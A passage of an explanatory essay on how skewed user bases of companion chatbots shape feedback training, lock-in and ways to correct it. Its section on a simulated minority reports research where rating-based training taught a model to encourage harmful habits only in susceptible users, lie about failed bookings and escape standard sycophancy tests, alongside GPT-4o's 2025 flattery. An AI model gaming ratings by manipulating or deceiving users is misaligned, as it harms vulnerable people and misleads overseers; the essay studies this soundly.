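The 0.1% figure seems to be a share of all ChatGPT users, most of whom had no access to GPT-4o, which would partly explain why it is so small. If one user in twenty paid for a subscription, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model. Even 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would be half a million people a day. The figure also doesn't measure how much those people used the model or how strongly they felt about it.

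Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but four days after the retirement the company removed the version that had been updated to match ChatGPT's. Wu notes that the most recent fixed version still available in August 2026 dated from November 2024. Someone with the technical skill to rebuild a companion through the interface might have found that the companion no longer sounded the same.

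### Who spoke up

In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts on X by 381 accounts from the first nine days of the August protest. More than half of the accounts posted only once, while the ten most active wrote 28% of the posts.

In about 27% of the posts, users expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and in 13% they described relying on it for work or other tasks. Some posts included both, but most included neither. One person grieved for an "emotional support cryptid" called Hugh, while another had lost GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business. Appeals to users' rights were almost twice as common in posts that mentioned losing a choice as in other posts (28% against 15%), but expressions of grief or betrayal were not significantly more common. Some of the anger was therefore about being forced to switch, and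 might have arisen even if GPT-5 had been just as warm.

Wu followed the hashtag for longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and in 38 languages. The 61,846 original posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A language model sorted the posts and could count one under two reasons. Checks on its accuracy are still preliminary, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

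The hashtag attracted people who wanted to keep GPT-4o, so neither study can show how many ChatGPT users agreed with them. The studies also don't show whether the protesters were mostly men or women, or mostly young or old.

Forum studies give a closer view of attached users but have similar gaps. *My Boyfriend is AI* draws on the 1,506 top-ranked posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members. About 17% of the posts concerned model updates and loss. One member described applying for a 13-hour shift to pay for access to GPT-4o. The study had no data on members' gender or age, and gender can't be inferred from the forum's name because the forum also welcomes people with AI girlfriends.

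In 10.2% of the posts, the relationship had begun by accident, often while the person was using ChatGPT for work, compared with 6.5% in which the person had sought a companion. Most posters didn't say how the relationship began, and people may be more likely to write about an accidental romance because it makes a better story. But if the pattern holds more widely, asking new users why they signed up would miss many of those who later become attached.

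Even in companion forums, romance is less dominant than the forums' names suggest. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) examined 5,504 posts from eight such communities, using search terms that favoured relationships and attachment. Only 45% of the posts were about the poster's own relationship with a chatbot. In a narrower set of 970 relationship-focused posts, about 46% concerned companionship, about 46% romance and 8% sexual content.

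### Ratings and protests

When OpenAI uses thumbs ratings as a reward, the ratings change the model's parameters without anyone deciding that a particular reply should be warmer. Users posting under #keep4o instead aimed their protest at the people who decide which models to offer. Of the 598 replies in Lai's sample, 231 addressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and 60 addressed the company's own account. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August by making the existing model available again, which required no new training.

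Complaints can also affect training indirectly, if staff respond by changing what they train for. OpenAI said that feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users" (both are paid plans) directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It did not say how much of this feedback came from ratings, complaints or interviews. The results included changes to the models' personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Unlike a change to the default personality, which affects everyone, a warmth setting lets attached users have what they want without imposing it on the rest. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

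Both routes favour the most active people. But a company can read a protest, ask who is behind it and decide to ignore it. Wu counted the most posts around the February retirement, more than in August, and OpenAI still retired GPT-4o. With ratings, the company makes no comparable decision unless someone there examines who gave them.

Some users also try to train their own companion. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI advised others, "When it drifts, say so. When it lands, affirm it." Such comments can steer the rest of a conversation, and can also affect the user's later conversations if ChatGPT stores the comments in its memory. They would affect other people's conversations only if OpenAI trained on them, and none of these studies shows that it did.

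### A simulated minority

The April update's problems were widespread enough for OpenAI to notice them over a weekend. A model that flattered or encouraged only a few people would be harder to catch. Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on ratings could produce such a model.

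The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model that Meta had trained to avoid harmful replies. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Some of these simulated users wanted help with a problem such as gambling or smoking, some were considering a risky choice, and others wanted to book a ticket or discuss politics. After each round, they trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then had it talk to a new set of users.

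At first every simulated user could be won over by bad behaviour. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging harmful habits, agreeing with extreme political views and claiming that failed bookings had gone through. The researchers had designed the ratings to reward this behaviour, so they were surprised less by its appearance than by how quickly it overcame the model's safety training.

The researchers then made the therapy-like conversations more realistic. Most users now gave good ratings to sound advice, and only a minority rewarded replies that endorsed harmful behaviour. Each user came with a short background note, which in some runs described the minority as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful replies while continuing to treat the others well. It also gave different advice to two users who were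 almost identical except for their character traits. The effect persisted when the notes no longer called anyone gullible.

So few users were enough to teach the model harmful encouragement because it could tell them apart from everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people ask for support and 20 of them reward harmful encouragement. Giving it to everyone would please only those 20, giving it to no one would please the other 980, and giving it only to the 20 would please all 1,000. The 20 add little to the average rating, but training still rewards the model for pleasing them, and the background notes let it do so without changing its replies to everyone else.

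Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. A user trial could also miss it. If approval rose from 50% to 90% among the 2% and stayed the same among everyone else, overall approval would rise by only 0.8 percentage points.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even when it made up three-quarters of the training set, did little to reduce harmful replies, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. But in the booking conversations, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began discouraging people from booking at all.

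The experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. No real users took part, because the researchers thought including them would be costly and possibly unethical. The simulated users rated every conversation, whereas real users rate very few replies. Real people may also reveal less about themselves, at least at first, than a background note does. The same harmful behaviour appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, but those models all date from 2024, and developers have since changed how they train models.

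Williams and colleagues cite a study with human raters that supports part of the simulation's result. In that study, published the same year by Wen and others, training on human ratings taught models to mislead the raters about whether answers were correct. OpenAI's failure in April 2025 showed that ratings from real users could contribute to harmful agreement in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. But OpenAI did not report that GPT-4o had treated susceptible users differently from others, and its post-mortems describe no test that would have detected this. ChatGPT's memory can give the model similar information to the background notes in the simulation, so a useful test would compare its replies to the same message with different memories attached.

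## How a skewed user base can sustain itself

Users' feedback affects how a companion replies, and its replies affect which users stay. If people who like the replies keep using the product and others leave, the next round of feedback will come mostly from people it already suits. The product could then keep the skew of its first users long after the people signing up had become more varied. This would be a form of lock-in, in which early users' norms persist because a product trained on their feedback keeps attracting or producing similar feedback.

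### From equal arrivals to an 80/20 split

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe this process with one equation for each group of users:

users next month = users this month × share who stay + new arrivals

The share of each group that stays depends on how well the current version serves that group. The developer then retrains on data from everyone using the product, so a group that has grown has more influence on the next version.

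Suppose 50 romance seekers and 50 casual chatters join a companion app each month. The first version happens to flirt, so 90% of the romance seekers stay from one month to the next, but only 60% of the casual chatters do. A year after the first 100 people join, the app has 373 romance seekers and 125 casual chatters. The number of romance seekers levels off at 500, when the 10% who leave each month equal the 50 who join. The number of casual chatters levels off at 125, because 40% of 125 is also 50.

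Equal numbers sign up, but romance seekers stay for ten months on average and casual chatters for two and a half, so the user base settles at an 80/20 split. If the first version had suited casual chatters instead, the app would have ended up with 500 of them and 125 romance seekers. In either case, someone who saw only the final user base could easily conclude that most people want whatever the app offered first.

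Casual chatters would have to make up more than 80% of arrivals to become the majority while the app still flirts. At exactly 80%, each group would settle at 200. The table shows how much this threshold depends on the gap in retention.

| Monthly retention (favoured group / other group) | User base with equal arrivals | Share of arrivals the other group needs for a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 60% | 500 and 125 (80/20) | Over 80% |
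| 90% / 80% | 500 and 250 (67/33) | Over 67% |
| 90% / 85% | 500 and 333 (60/40) | Over 60% |

This kind of lock-in can end abruptly. If casual chatters rose to 85% of arrivals, they would take 17 months to outnumber the romance seekers. If the company then adapted the companion to its new majority, the user base would move towards 850 casual chatters and 38 romance seekers.

The example assumes that the larger group gets the companion it wants, but a reward model may not always favor the larger group. In the earlier example of flirtatious and neutral replies, flirtation scored higher only when romance seekers supplied more than about 66% of the ratings. If everyone rated equally often, flirtation would win in an app with 80% romance seekers and lose in one with 20%, so either user base could sustain itself. If the app started with equal numbers of romance seekers and casual chatters, however,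 the neutral reply would win, because casual chatters felt more strongly. The app would settle on flirtation only if romance seekers dominated the early ratings, as they might if it was first advertised as an AI girlfriend.

Hashimoto and colleagues also show that a product can drift towards one group even when its users start out evenly split. In one of their examples, half the users want a value of −1, half want +1, and the developer chooses the average. The value could be a companion's warmth. A user whose ideal is a distance d from the actual warmth stays with probability e^(−d²).

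With equal groups, the warmth is 0 and 37% of each group stay. If the group that wants more warmth happens to make up 51% of users, the warmth rises to 0.02. Then 38.3% of that group stay, compared with 35.3% of the other, and the split widens to about 51.1/48.9. It widens further each round. The even split would be stable if users' decisions to stay depended less on small changes in warmth, or if pleasing one group displeased the other less.

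A developer who gave the larger group exactly what it wanted, instead of an average, would have no such safety margin. Even the smallest majority would move the product all the way to its side, however patient the product's users were. A fully optimised chatbot that gives nearly everyone the reply the majority prefers comes close to this.

### An experiment with autocomplete

Hashimoto and colleagues tested part of the theory on people. They built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets, varying the share written in African-American English from 10% to 90%, with the rest in Standard American English. They then asked 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to retype ten tweets in one of the two dialects using one of the systems. Afterwards the workers rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system.

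With ordinary training, the group typing African-American English had a median satisfaction of 3.7 out of 5, and about 70% would have continued. A training method designed to protect the worst-served users (explained in the next section) raised these figures to 4.0 and 85%, and only slightly reduced satisfaction and retention among those typing Standard American English. Under the retention equation, raising a group's retention from 70% to 85% doubles its eventual size.

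A live trial would have cost too much, so the researchers put the workers' answers into the equation to simulate users leaving and returning. The workers also typed tweets they had been given, which may not have been in their own dialect. The experiment supports the link between training data and people's willingness to stay, but the growth of the gap over time is a prediction. Chai's trials are better evidence that a reward model can change real retention, though they do not show which groups stayed.

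People who leave one product may also find another that suits them better. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022), a mathematical study of competing services, finds that different groups often end up with different providers. Small groups can then be better off than with only one provider. A girlfriend app full of romance seekers does little harm if casual chatters have another product to use. The problem is greater when many people use a general chatbot for lack of a good alternative, or when a group is too small for any company to serve.

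### When exposure changes what people want

In the retention equation, people's tastes are fixed, but using a companion may change them. In the four-week trial described earlier, Kirk and colleagues asked participants before and after how likely they were to seek companionship from AI in future. Those who talked to the warm versions finished 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who talked to the cold ones, after adjusting for their earlier answers. Talking about emotional matters instead of politics raised the score by 7.5 points. In a separate trial where people had only one session with the chatbot, its warmth made no detectable difference a month later.

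In a live app, long-standing users might want companionship more than newcomers do because those who wanted it less have left. Kirk and colleagues' trial largely avoids this problem, because they assigned the versions at random, only about 9% of participants dropped out after starting, and the dropout rate did not differ between versions.

In the first session, participants rated the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. Yet over the month, people became sadder when each week's conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster with warmer versions. Overall, 23% of participants became sadder to stop while liking the chatbot less.

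A company could draw different conclusions from different kinds of feedback. Ratings from long-standing users would show that warmth had lost much of its advantage. If attached users kept returning anyway, a reward based on return visits would still favour warmth.

Even a small change in what users want could make a skew harder to reverse. In the app with 500 romance seekers and 125 casual chatters, suppose 5% of the casual chatters start seeking romance each month, while 40% still leave. The split would change only slightly, from 80/20 to 83/17. But casual chatters would now need to make up more than 90% of arrivals to become the majority, instead of 80%, because some of them would keep becoming romance seekers.

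The 5% is invented, and the trial can't be used to estimate the real figure, because it measured intentions rather than later behavior and paid people to keep talking. The six-point difference is also modest. The growing appeal of the cold versions suggests that users who disliked a cooler companion at first might get used to it if they stayed, which could help a company change course.

Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones behaved more as if they were seeking a relationship, by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Training on the reactions of increasingly attached users could produce this trend, but so could developers copying one another or deliberately making chatbots friendlier.

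### Characters that early users leave behind

Early users can influence newcomers without any model training. On Character.AI, each conversation opens with a greeting from the user who created the character. The greeting sets the scene for both the user and the language model, which also reads it. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) studied 2.1 million English greetings collected between July 2024 and January 2025.

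Many greetings give the user a role in a story. Two annotators, who did not know the study's purpose, each compared the user with the other characters in 300 greetings. They judged the user less powerful in 43% of cases and more powerful in 17%. They judged the user more feminine in 33% and less feminine in 10%, with the rest about equal or unclear. Popular plots included arranged marriages to princes or mafia bosses, and boyfriends who would rather play video games than pay attention to the user.

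Someone who opens one of these characters starts in a role that an earlier user chose. Rebalancing the ratings used to train the model would not change that role, because it is written into the greeting.

Lee and Joseph found that 1.6% of the characters they collected, about 48,000, accounted for more than 80% of all interactions. If the site promotes characters that are already popular, early favourites could stay ahead of newer ones that people would like just as much. Lee and Joseph did not test this, and their data come from a single period, which can't show whether old characters kept their lead.

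The greetings also don't show who the early users were. Pew found that among American adults, more men than women used Character.AI, yet these greetings more often cast the user as feminine. Teenagers, whom Pew did not survey, may account for some of the difference. The people who write popular characters may also differ from those who talk to them. The researchers probably over-sampled active creators, because they found users by following links from characters on the homepage.

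Many of the norms on Character.AI came from outside the site. At least a quarter of the characters belonged to existing fictional worlds or other fandoms, and Lee and Joseph note that the difficult boyfriends resemble those in published romance fiction. Newcomers may find these stories on the site because the stories were popular long before it existed, not because its first users established them.

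Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, which made a better test possible. If characters written by teenagers are still available and remain popular with adults, their norms will have outlasted the users who introduced them.

### The Lock-in Hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that language models learn opinions from people, repeat them to users who trust the models, and then learn the same opinions again from those users. They argue that this could eventually leave a whole population confident in false beliefs. The process doesn't require a skewed user base or require users to leave.

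Their mathematical model has people estimating an unknown number. Each person gathers evidence and also hears an AI's estimate, which the AI has built partly from that person's own opinion. People mistake this for independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice, and the AI then learns from the result. The group converges on a wrong answer if

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

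A trust of 1 means giving another's opinion as much weight as one's own. With 100 users, the condition holds even if both kinds of trust are only slightly above 0.1. But if the AI gives each of the 100 users a weight of 1/100, the left side reduces to the users' trust in the AI, so lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person tends to fall as a group grows, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

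The model also assumes that there is a correct answer and that everyone is trying to find it. There is no correct answer to how warm a companion should be, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to a companion's manner.

The team then simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and gave them opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, an "authority" played by the same model read everyone's opinions and issued a summary, and the simulated people updated their views. Opinions on all four topics converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. One topic was whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. The average opinion on it moved from about 0.5 to around 0.9.

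The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and one language model wrote both sides of every exchange. Some of the convergence may therefore reflect the instructions or that model's tendencies. Real people might also use new evidence from outside the group to correct a shared mistake, but the simulated people received none.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT's models. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing mainly on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety on these subjects fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.

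The trend in variety turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. When the team followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for other influences, all six measures fell with new versions, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The fall in the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

The timing is suggestive, because most other influences on what people write change gradually. But a new version might also attract different tasks or make some requests easier without reinforcing anyone's beliefs. Qiu and colleagues write that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops". People can also write about fewer subjects without changing their opinions on any of them.

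The paper offers a plausible mechanism and early signs that users' messages become less varied. It does not demonstrate lock-in, which would require showing that the narrowing persists and resists contrary evidence. It also does not test whether one group's feedback changes how a chatbot treats another group.

### ChatGPT's changing gender balance

ChatGPT's user base became less skewed over time. In early 2023, about 80% of its weekly users had typically male names, according to Harvard Gazette's *The fear* (2025), which reports on *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users whose names could be classified, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. That share was still rising in the first quarter of 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption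 broadened in early 2026* (2026).

Names are an imperfect guide to gender, and these figures leave out people whose names OpenAI could not classify. But a change this large is probably real, and Pew's survey also found that equal shares of American men and women used ChatGPT. The balance still varies between countries. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) lists Brazil and Poland among the places where users with feminine names most clearly send more messages than users with masculine names, and Pakistan and Mali among those where the reverse is true.

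In the 90/60 example, women could have become the majority only by making up more than 80% of arrivals. They probably didn't need so large a share of ChatGPT's arrivals, partly because ChatGPT grew so quickly. The example assumes a constant number of arrivals, so newcomers gradually become a smaller part of the user base. If a product whose users are 37% women quadruples in size and nobody leaves, women need to make up only 57% of the newcomers to reach 52% of the total.

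The example also assumes that pleasing one group drives away the other. That may rarely be true of ChatGPT, because people use it mainly for practical help. OpenAI classifies 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing and only 11% as expressing, which covers personal reflection and play. A model that has learned to improve cover letters from men's feedback will probably improve women's cover letters too. Men and women would then keep using ChatGPT at similar rates, and the mix of users would depend on who signs up. Romance seekers and casual chatters on a companion app are more likely to want incompatible things, so ChatGPT's history is weaker evidence about them.

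A general chatbot can also treat users differently and learn from more than their ratings. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommendation system in which bias disappears over time as the system collects better information about each user's interests. In another simulation, the system learns only about items it has recommended, and it takes much longer to collect representative data on one group than the other. Similarly, a companion that never offers a less warm reply gets no feedback on how users would respond to one.

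ChatGPT's history shows that early users don't necessarily determine who joins later. OpenAI has not published how the model's manner changed as more women joined, so it is unclear whether the early users' norms disappeared. The newcomers may have changed its replies or found the existing ones good enough. If motive matters more than gender, the gender balance could also change without much change in what the raters reward.

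### Redesigning a product for new users

In the example, the companion changes only through training on its current users' reactions. But a company can also decide to pursue different users. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added companions to its chatbot Grok, including Ani, an anime girlfriend who could strip to her underwear on command, according to Euronews (2025). Bedigan (2025) reported that two days after the launch, Musk posted a picture of a male companion, later named Valentine, whose personality was inspired by the love interests in *Twilight* and *Fifty Shades of Grey*.

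Valentine was probably meant to appeal to women, though men may like him too. Futurism linked the character to an old post in which Musk recalled that his Marquis de Sade costume had been popular with women who had read *Fifty Shades*. Two days of ratings of Ani could not have taught a model to become Valentine, so someone at xAI chose to offer a different character, whatever Ani's users preferred. None of these reports shows whether Valentine brought in more women.

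In July 2024, Axios' *The AI boyfriend business is booming* (2024) described a growing number of women using companion apps, which people stereotypically associated with lonely men. A company that notices such demand has a commercial reason to serve it, even if most of its current users want something else.

In the 90/60 example, a new character that raised casual chatters' retention to 90% would eventually increase their number from 125 to 500, even if arrivals stayed the same. But the benefit could fade if the company trained both characters with one reward model. Romance seekers would still supply about 80% of the ratings at launch, so training could make the new character flirt too.

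Governments can force a redesign too. After China introduced a rule on AI systems that provide sustained emotional interaction, its three leading AI companies removed custom companion personas but kept their general assistants, according to Just Security. A company can also protect early users' norms through design, as Luka did when it restored sexual conversations for Replika's existing users but not for new ones.

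## Ways to correct for a skewed user base

Developers who cannot change a companion product's user base can still change how training treats its users' feedback. Every such correction needs a target population. If romance seekers supply 80% of an app's ratings, that share may match its active users but is far higher than among the public. In the Elon survey, only about 2% of American adult internet users had recently used AI for romantic chat.

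### Whose preferences should count

The argument for relying on feedback from current users is that they live with the companion's manner and often pay for the product. But this group excludes people whom earlier versions drove away.

Possible users include those people, along with anyone else who might join if the companion suited them. Counting possible users would weaken the cycle in which a product learns only from people it already pleases, and a company that wants to grow has a commercial reason to count them. But they are hard to find, because nobody has a list of them and who qualifies depends on how the product might change.

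The argument for including ratings from the general public is that companions also affect people who don't use them. If a companion tells the user whose birthday was forgotten to stop speaking to her sister, the user may be delighted with the advice, but the sister can't rate it. On the other hand, most of the public will never want an AI girlfriend, and a companion that flirted in the way the average adult approves of might please none of its users.

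The right target may therefore differ from one question to another. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that paid raters can play, which helps to sort the questions:

- **Extension.** Raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to examine. The company should pick raters who think as it does, and can overrule them.
- **Evidence.** Raters tell the company something it doesn't know. For a medical fact, they need expertise. For what a population likes, they should usually be a representative sample of it.
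- **Authority.** Raters settle a question because they represent the people it affects, as a "mini-legislature" would. The company has to choose them randomly or representatively, and agree to accept answers it dislikes.

A skewed user base does no harm when feedback is treated as extension, but it misleads when feedback is treated as evidence of a population's tastes. It also defeats any claim that the feedback has authority. Users who volunteer thumbs-up ratings can give evidence about themselves, but nobody chose them to decide for others.

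Coyne would leave a chatbot's tone mostly to its designers, perhaps informed by what customers like, and give politically controversial questions to a representative body. The two kinds of question would have different raters and separate training procedures. For a companion, users' ratings might guide how playful it is, while a public panel decided whether it is allowed to discourage people from seeing their families. It will sometimes be hard to decide which group should judge a trait. Warmth seems to be a matter of tone, but in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warm chatbot left people more interested in AI companionship.

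Coyne also warns against presenting a company's choices as those of its raters. If the company picks the raters and decides how much each rater's feedback counts, it can't easily excuse a harmful reply by saying that users wanted it.

### Reweighting

Once a developer has chosen a target population, the simplest correction is to count some ratings more than others. Each group's weight is its share of the target divided by its share of the ratings. The table shows the weights for an app with 1,000 ratings whose developer wants romance seekers and casual chatters to count equally.

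| | Romance seekers | Casual chatters |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 800 | 200 |
| Share of ratings | 80% | 20% |
| Target share | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Weighted total | 500 | 500 |

During training, the developer multiplies the penalty for mispredicting each choice by the rater's weight. In the earlier example of flirtatious and neutral replies, this would give the neutral reply the higher score, as a balanced sample would.

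The price is precision. One careless choice by a casual chatter now has four times the influence of one by a romance seeker. Survey statisticians measure the loss with this formula:

effective number of ratings = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Here the formula gives 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640. The 1,000 weighted ratings are about as precise as 640 from a sample that already matched the target, so the margin of error is 25% wider. With the twelve-to-one split in the first section's hypothetical app, 1,300 ratings would be only about as precise as 369. A company with millions of ratings can lose this much precision and still have enough. But the formula assumes every rating is independent, so if ten people gave all 200 of the casual ratings, the true precision would be much lower.

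A larger sample won't help if the few raters from a group don't represent it. In the birthday example, 80% of romance seekers but only 20% of casual chatters preferred sympathy to advice, so sympathy should win 50% of comparisons if the two groups count equally. But suppose the app has always been sympathetic, and many casual chatters who disliked that have left. Among those who stayed to rate replies, half prefer sympathy. Sympathy then wins 74% of the unweighted comparisons and 65% of the weighted ones. Ten times as many ratings from the same people would produce the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error.

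A developer could reduce this error by relying more on ratings from people's first few days, before the unhappy ones leave, or by asking people who cancel to compare some replies. Giving some ratings more weight cannot correct for a subgroup that has supplied none.

Reweighting also requires personal data that many people would rather not give a chatbot company. To weight users by motive, the company has to record who wants romance, and recording sexuality or ethnicity is at least as intrusive. European data protection law places extra restrictions on information about people's sex lives and sexual orientation. A company that asks users about their motives when they sign up will miss those who become attached later. Privacy measures can also make reweighting impossible, as may have happened when Luka shuffled snippets of Replika conversations.

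The training method that Hashimoto and colleagues tested on autocomplete doesn't need labels showing which group each person belongs to. Ordinary training minimises the average error, whereas their method ignores errors below a threshold and squares the amount by which larger errors exceed it. With a threshold of 1, an error of 2 counts as 1, and an error of 4 counts as 9. Training therefore concentrates on the people the model serves worst, which limits the error for any group above a chosen minimum size.

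Large errors in companion ratings don't always come from a neglected group. Some come from people who tap buttons at random, and this method would give their ratings extra weight. It also can't help people who left before the developer collected the data.

### Estimating group sizes from choices alone

Kim and colleagues also don't use labels, but they have a different goal, which they call population-proportional alignment. If 30% of raters like the neutral reply best, the chatbot should give it about 30% of the time, instead of never.

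Choices between pairs of replies put an upper limit on the percentage of people whose favourite is a given reply, though they don't determine the exact figure. If a reply wins only 30% of its comparisons with some rival, it can be the favourite of at most 30% of people, because everyone whose favourite it is would have chosen it. Each reply's upper limit is therefore its lowest win rate against any rival. The method divides each reply's limit by the sum of all the limits and gives the reply with that probability.

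Suppose raters rank three replies, one flirtatious, one neutral and one curt, from best to worst. Half rank them flirtatious, neutral, curt. Another 30% rank them neutral, curt, flirtatious, and the remaining 20% rank them curt, neutral, flirtatious.

| Reply | Raters who like it best | Lowest win rate | How often the chatbot gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flirtatious | 50% | 50% | 41.7% |
| Neutral | 30% | 50% | 41.7% |
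| Curt | 20% | 20% | 16.7% |

The limits add up to 1.2, and Kim and colleagues prove that every group's favourite gets at least 1/1.2, or 83%, of its fair share. A developer can calculate this guarantee from the log without knowing the true shares. With only two replies, the limits add up to 1 and the result is exactly proportional. The guarantee can be weak with many replies, because no method that uses only pairwise choices can guarantee more than 2/M of a fair share in every possible population, where M is the number of replies. With 20 replies, that is 10%.

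The method also limits what a group can gain by lying about its preferences. A group that makes up a share w of raters cannot push its favourite above (w + 1)/2 of the output, so 20% of raters can get at most 60%. The usual reward-model procedure and Nash learning have no such limit.

In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional method gave even the worst-treated group's favourite 49% of its fair share. Under both the usual procedure and Nash learning, at least one group's favourite received nothing. But the films the proportional method picked beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for the usual procedure.

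The gains were less consistent when the team trained a small language model on choices made by GPT-4.1, which stood in for groups of people. In a test of writing style, the worst-treated group received 50% of its fair share, up from 38% with a standard training method. In a test of how expert the answers should be, that figure rose only from 13% to 14%.

The main problem with using this method for a skewed companion app is that it matches the chatbot's responses to the raters' preferences, not the public's. If 80% of ratings come from people seeking romance, a perfectly proportional chatbot will flirt 80% of the time, regardless of what the public wants. The method can only correct for training's tendency to turn a majority preference into nearly uniform output.

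The method also assumes that people always choose the reply they rank higher. In the earlier worked example, romance seekers picked the flirtatious reply only 73% of the time, so it won 59% of comparisons although they gave 80% of the ratings. A chatbot trained with this method would flirt 59% of the time. Even if a random mix of replies is fair overall, it will often give an individual user the wrong one. The method makes more sense where an app shows several drafts and lets the user pick one.

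### Scoring replies for a particular user

A developer can avoid settling on one tone for everyone by giving the reward model information about each user.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, tested this at Meta with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. A language model wrote a short description of each user's preferences based on their past conversations. The team then generated 64 replies to each request, scored them with a reward model that was given the description, and trained a small Llama model to prefer the highest-scoring reply to the lowest-scoring one.

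The evaluation used OpenAI's o3 model to compare the results with ChatGPT's original replies. The personalised version won 61.0% of comparisons on fit with the user's preferences, while a version trained on the same requests with a generic reward won 52.7%. The gap in overall quality was smaller, at 51.3% to 47.9%. Ten people also compared 50 replies each and preferred the personalised model to the original Llama in 74% of cases, but they did not compare it with the generic version.

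In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% preferred serious, formal replies and 4.9% preferred casual, friendly ones. A single reward model trained on their preferences would probably make a stiff companion, so this method could matter for companion products. However, the tests used 100 people with at least ten conversations each and do not show how well the method serves newcomers, who have no history to summarise.

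In a related experiment, the team trained the model on users' follow-up comments. Comments from 1,268 people produced a better model than a similar amount of data from ten people. This supports limiting how much data any one user contributes. The main sampling limits that Meta listed for its AI characters do not include such a limit.

The comments also needed heavy filtering. Training improved results on the user-based tests by 23.4 points with filtering, but by only 2.5 points without it. Jin and colleagues count feedback "misaligned with common expectations" as noise, but this could be what a personalised model should learn from a user with unusual tastes.

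In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to a companion model. Their reward model infers from the conversation what kind of person the user is and what they need at that moment, then assesses whether a reply suits them. In the paper's example, an avoidant person would find a reply too forward, while a more expressive person would find the same reply natural. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted and graded the replies, and the person who had taken part in each conversation checked the drafts and grades. The team did not want annotators to score other people's conversations, because the scores would drift towards the annotators' own tastes.

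The 32-billion-parameter reward model picked the better reply 93.3% of the time when the test conversations and preferences came from the same annotators as its training data. When another company's model had written the replies, the reward model's accuracy fell to 69%, while Gemini reached 92%. A companion company should therefore be wary of using such a model on new kinds of users or replies.

The finished companion beat the model it was built from in 79.9% of comparisons, but beat Kimi-K2, a general-purpose model, in only 38%. An AI judge decided the winners, so these results are weak evidence of how real users would feel.

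Personalisation can also entrench whatever a user already rewards. Suppose a companion app offers a woman one flirtatious and one neutral draft, and she picks the flirtatious one 60% of the time. The app then offers her mostly flirtatious drafts. A month later, almost all her recent history is flirtation, and a summary of it describes someone who wants little else. Her own early choices have locked in the companion's behaviour, without any influence from other users. This could get much worse. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in the few users who rewarded it for doing so.

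Inferring needs from behaviour can lead a system to override what users say they want. Zhang and colleagues argue, plausibly, that people are poor judges of what comfort they need, and that someone who asks for enthusiasm may want calm advice when under stress. But if a user says she wants less flirting and still answers when the companion flirts, a system that trusts her behaviour over her words will keep flirting. Developers could let users read and correct the system's description of them, and keep offering drafts that contradict it. They could also apply some standards to everyone, so that the companion never encourages a user to gamble, even if that user has approved of such replies before.

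### Recruited panels and audits by group

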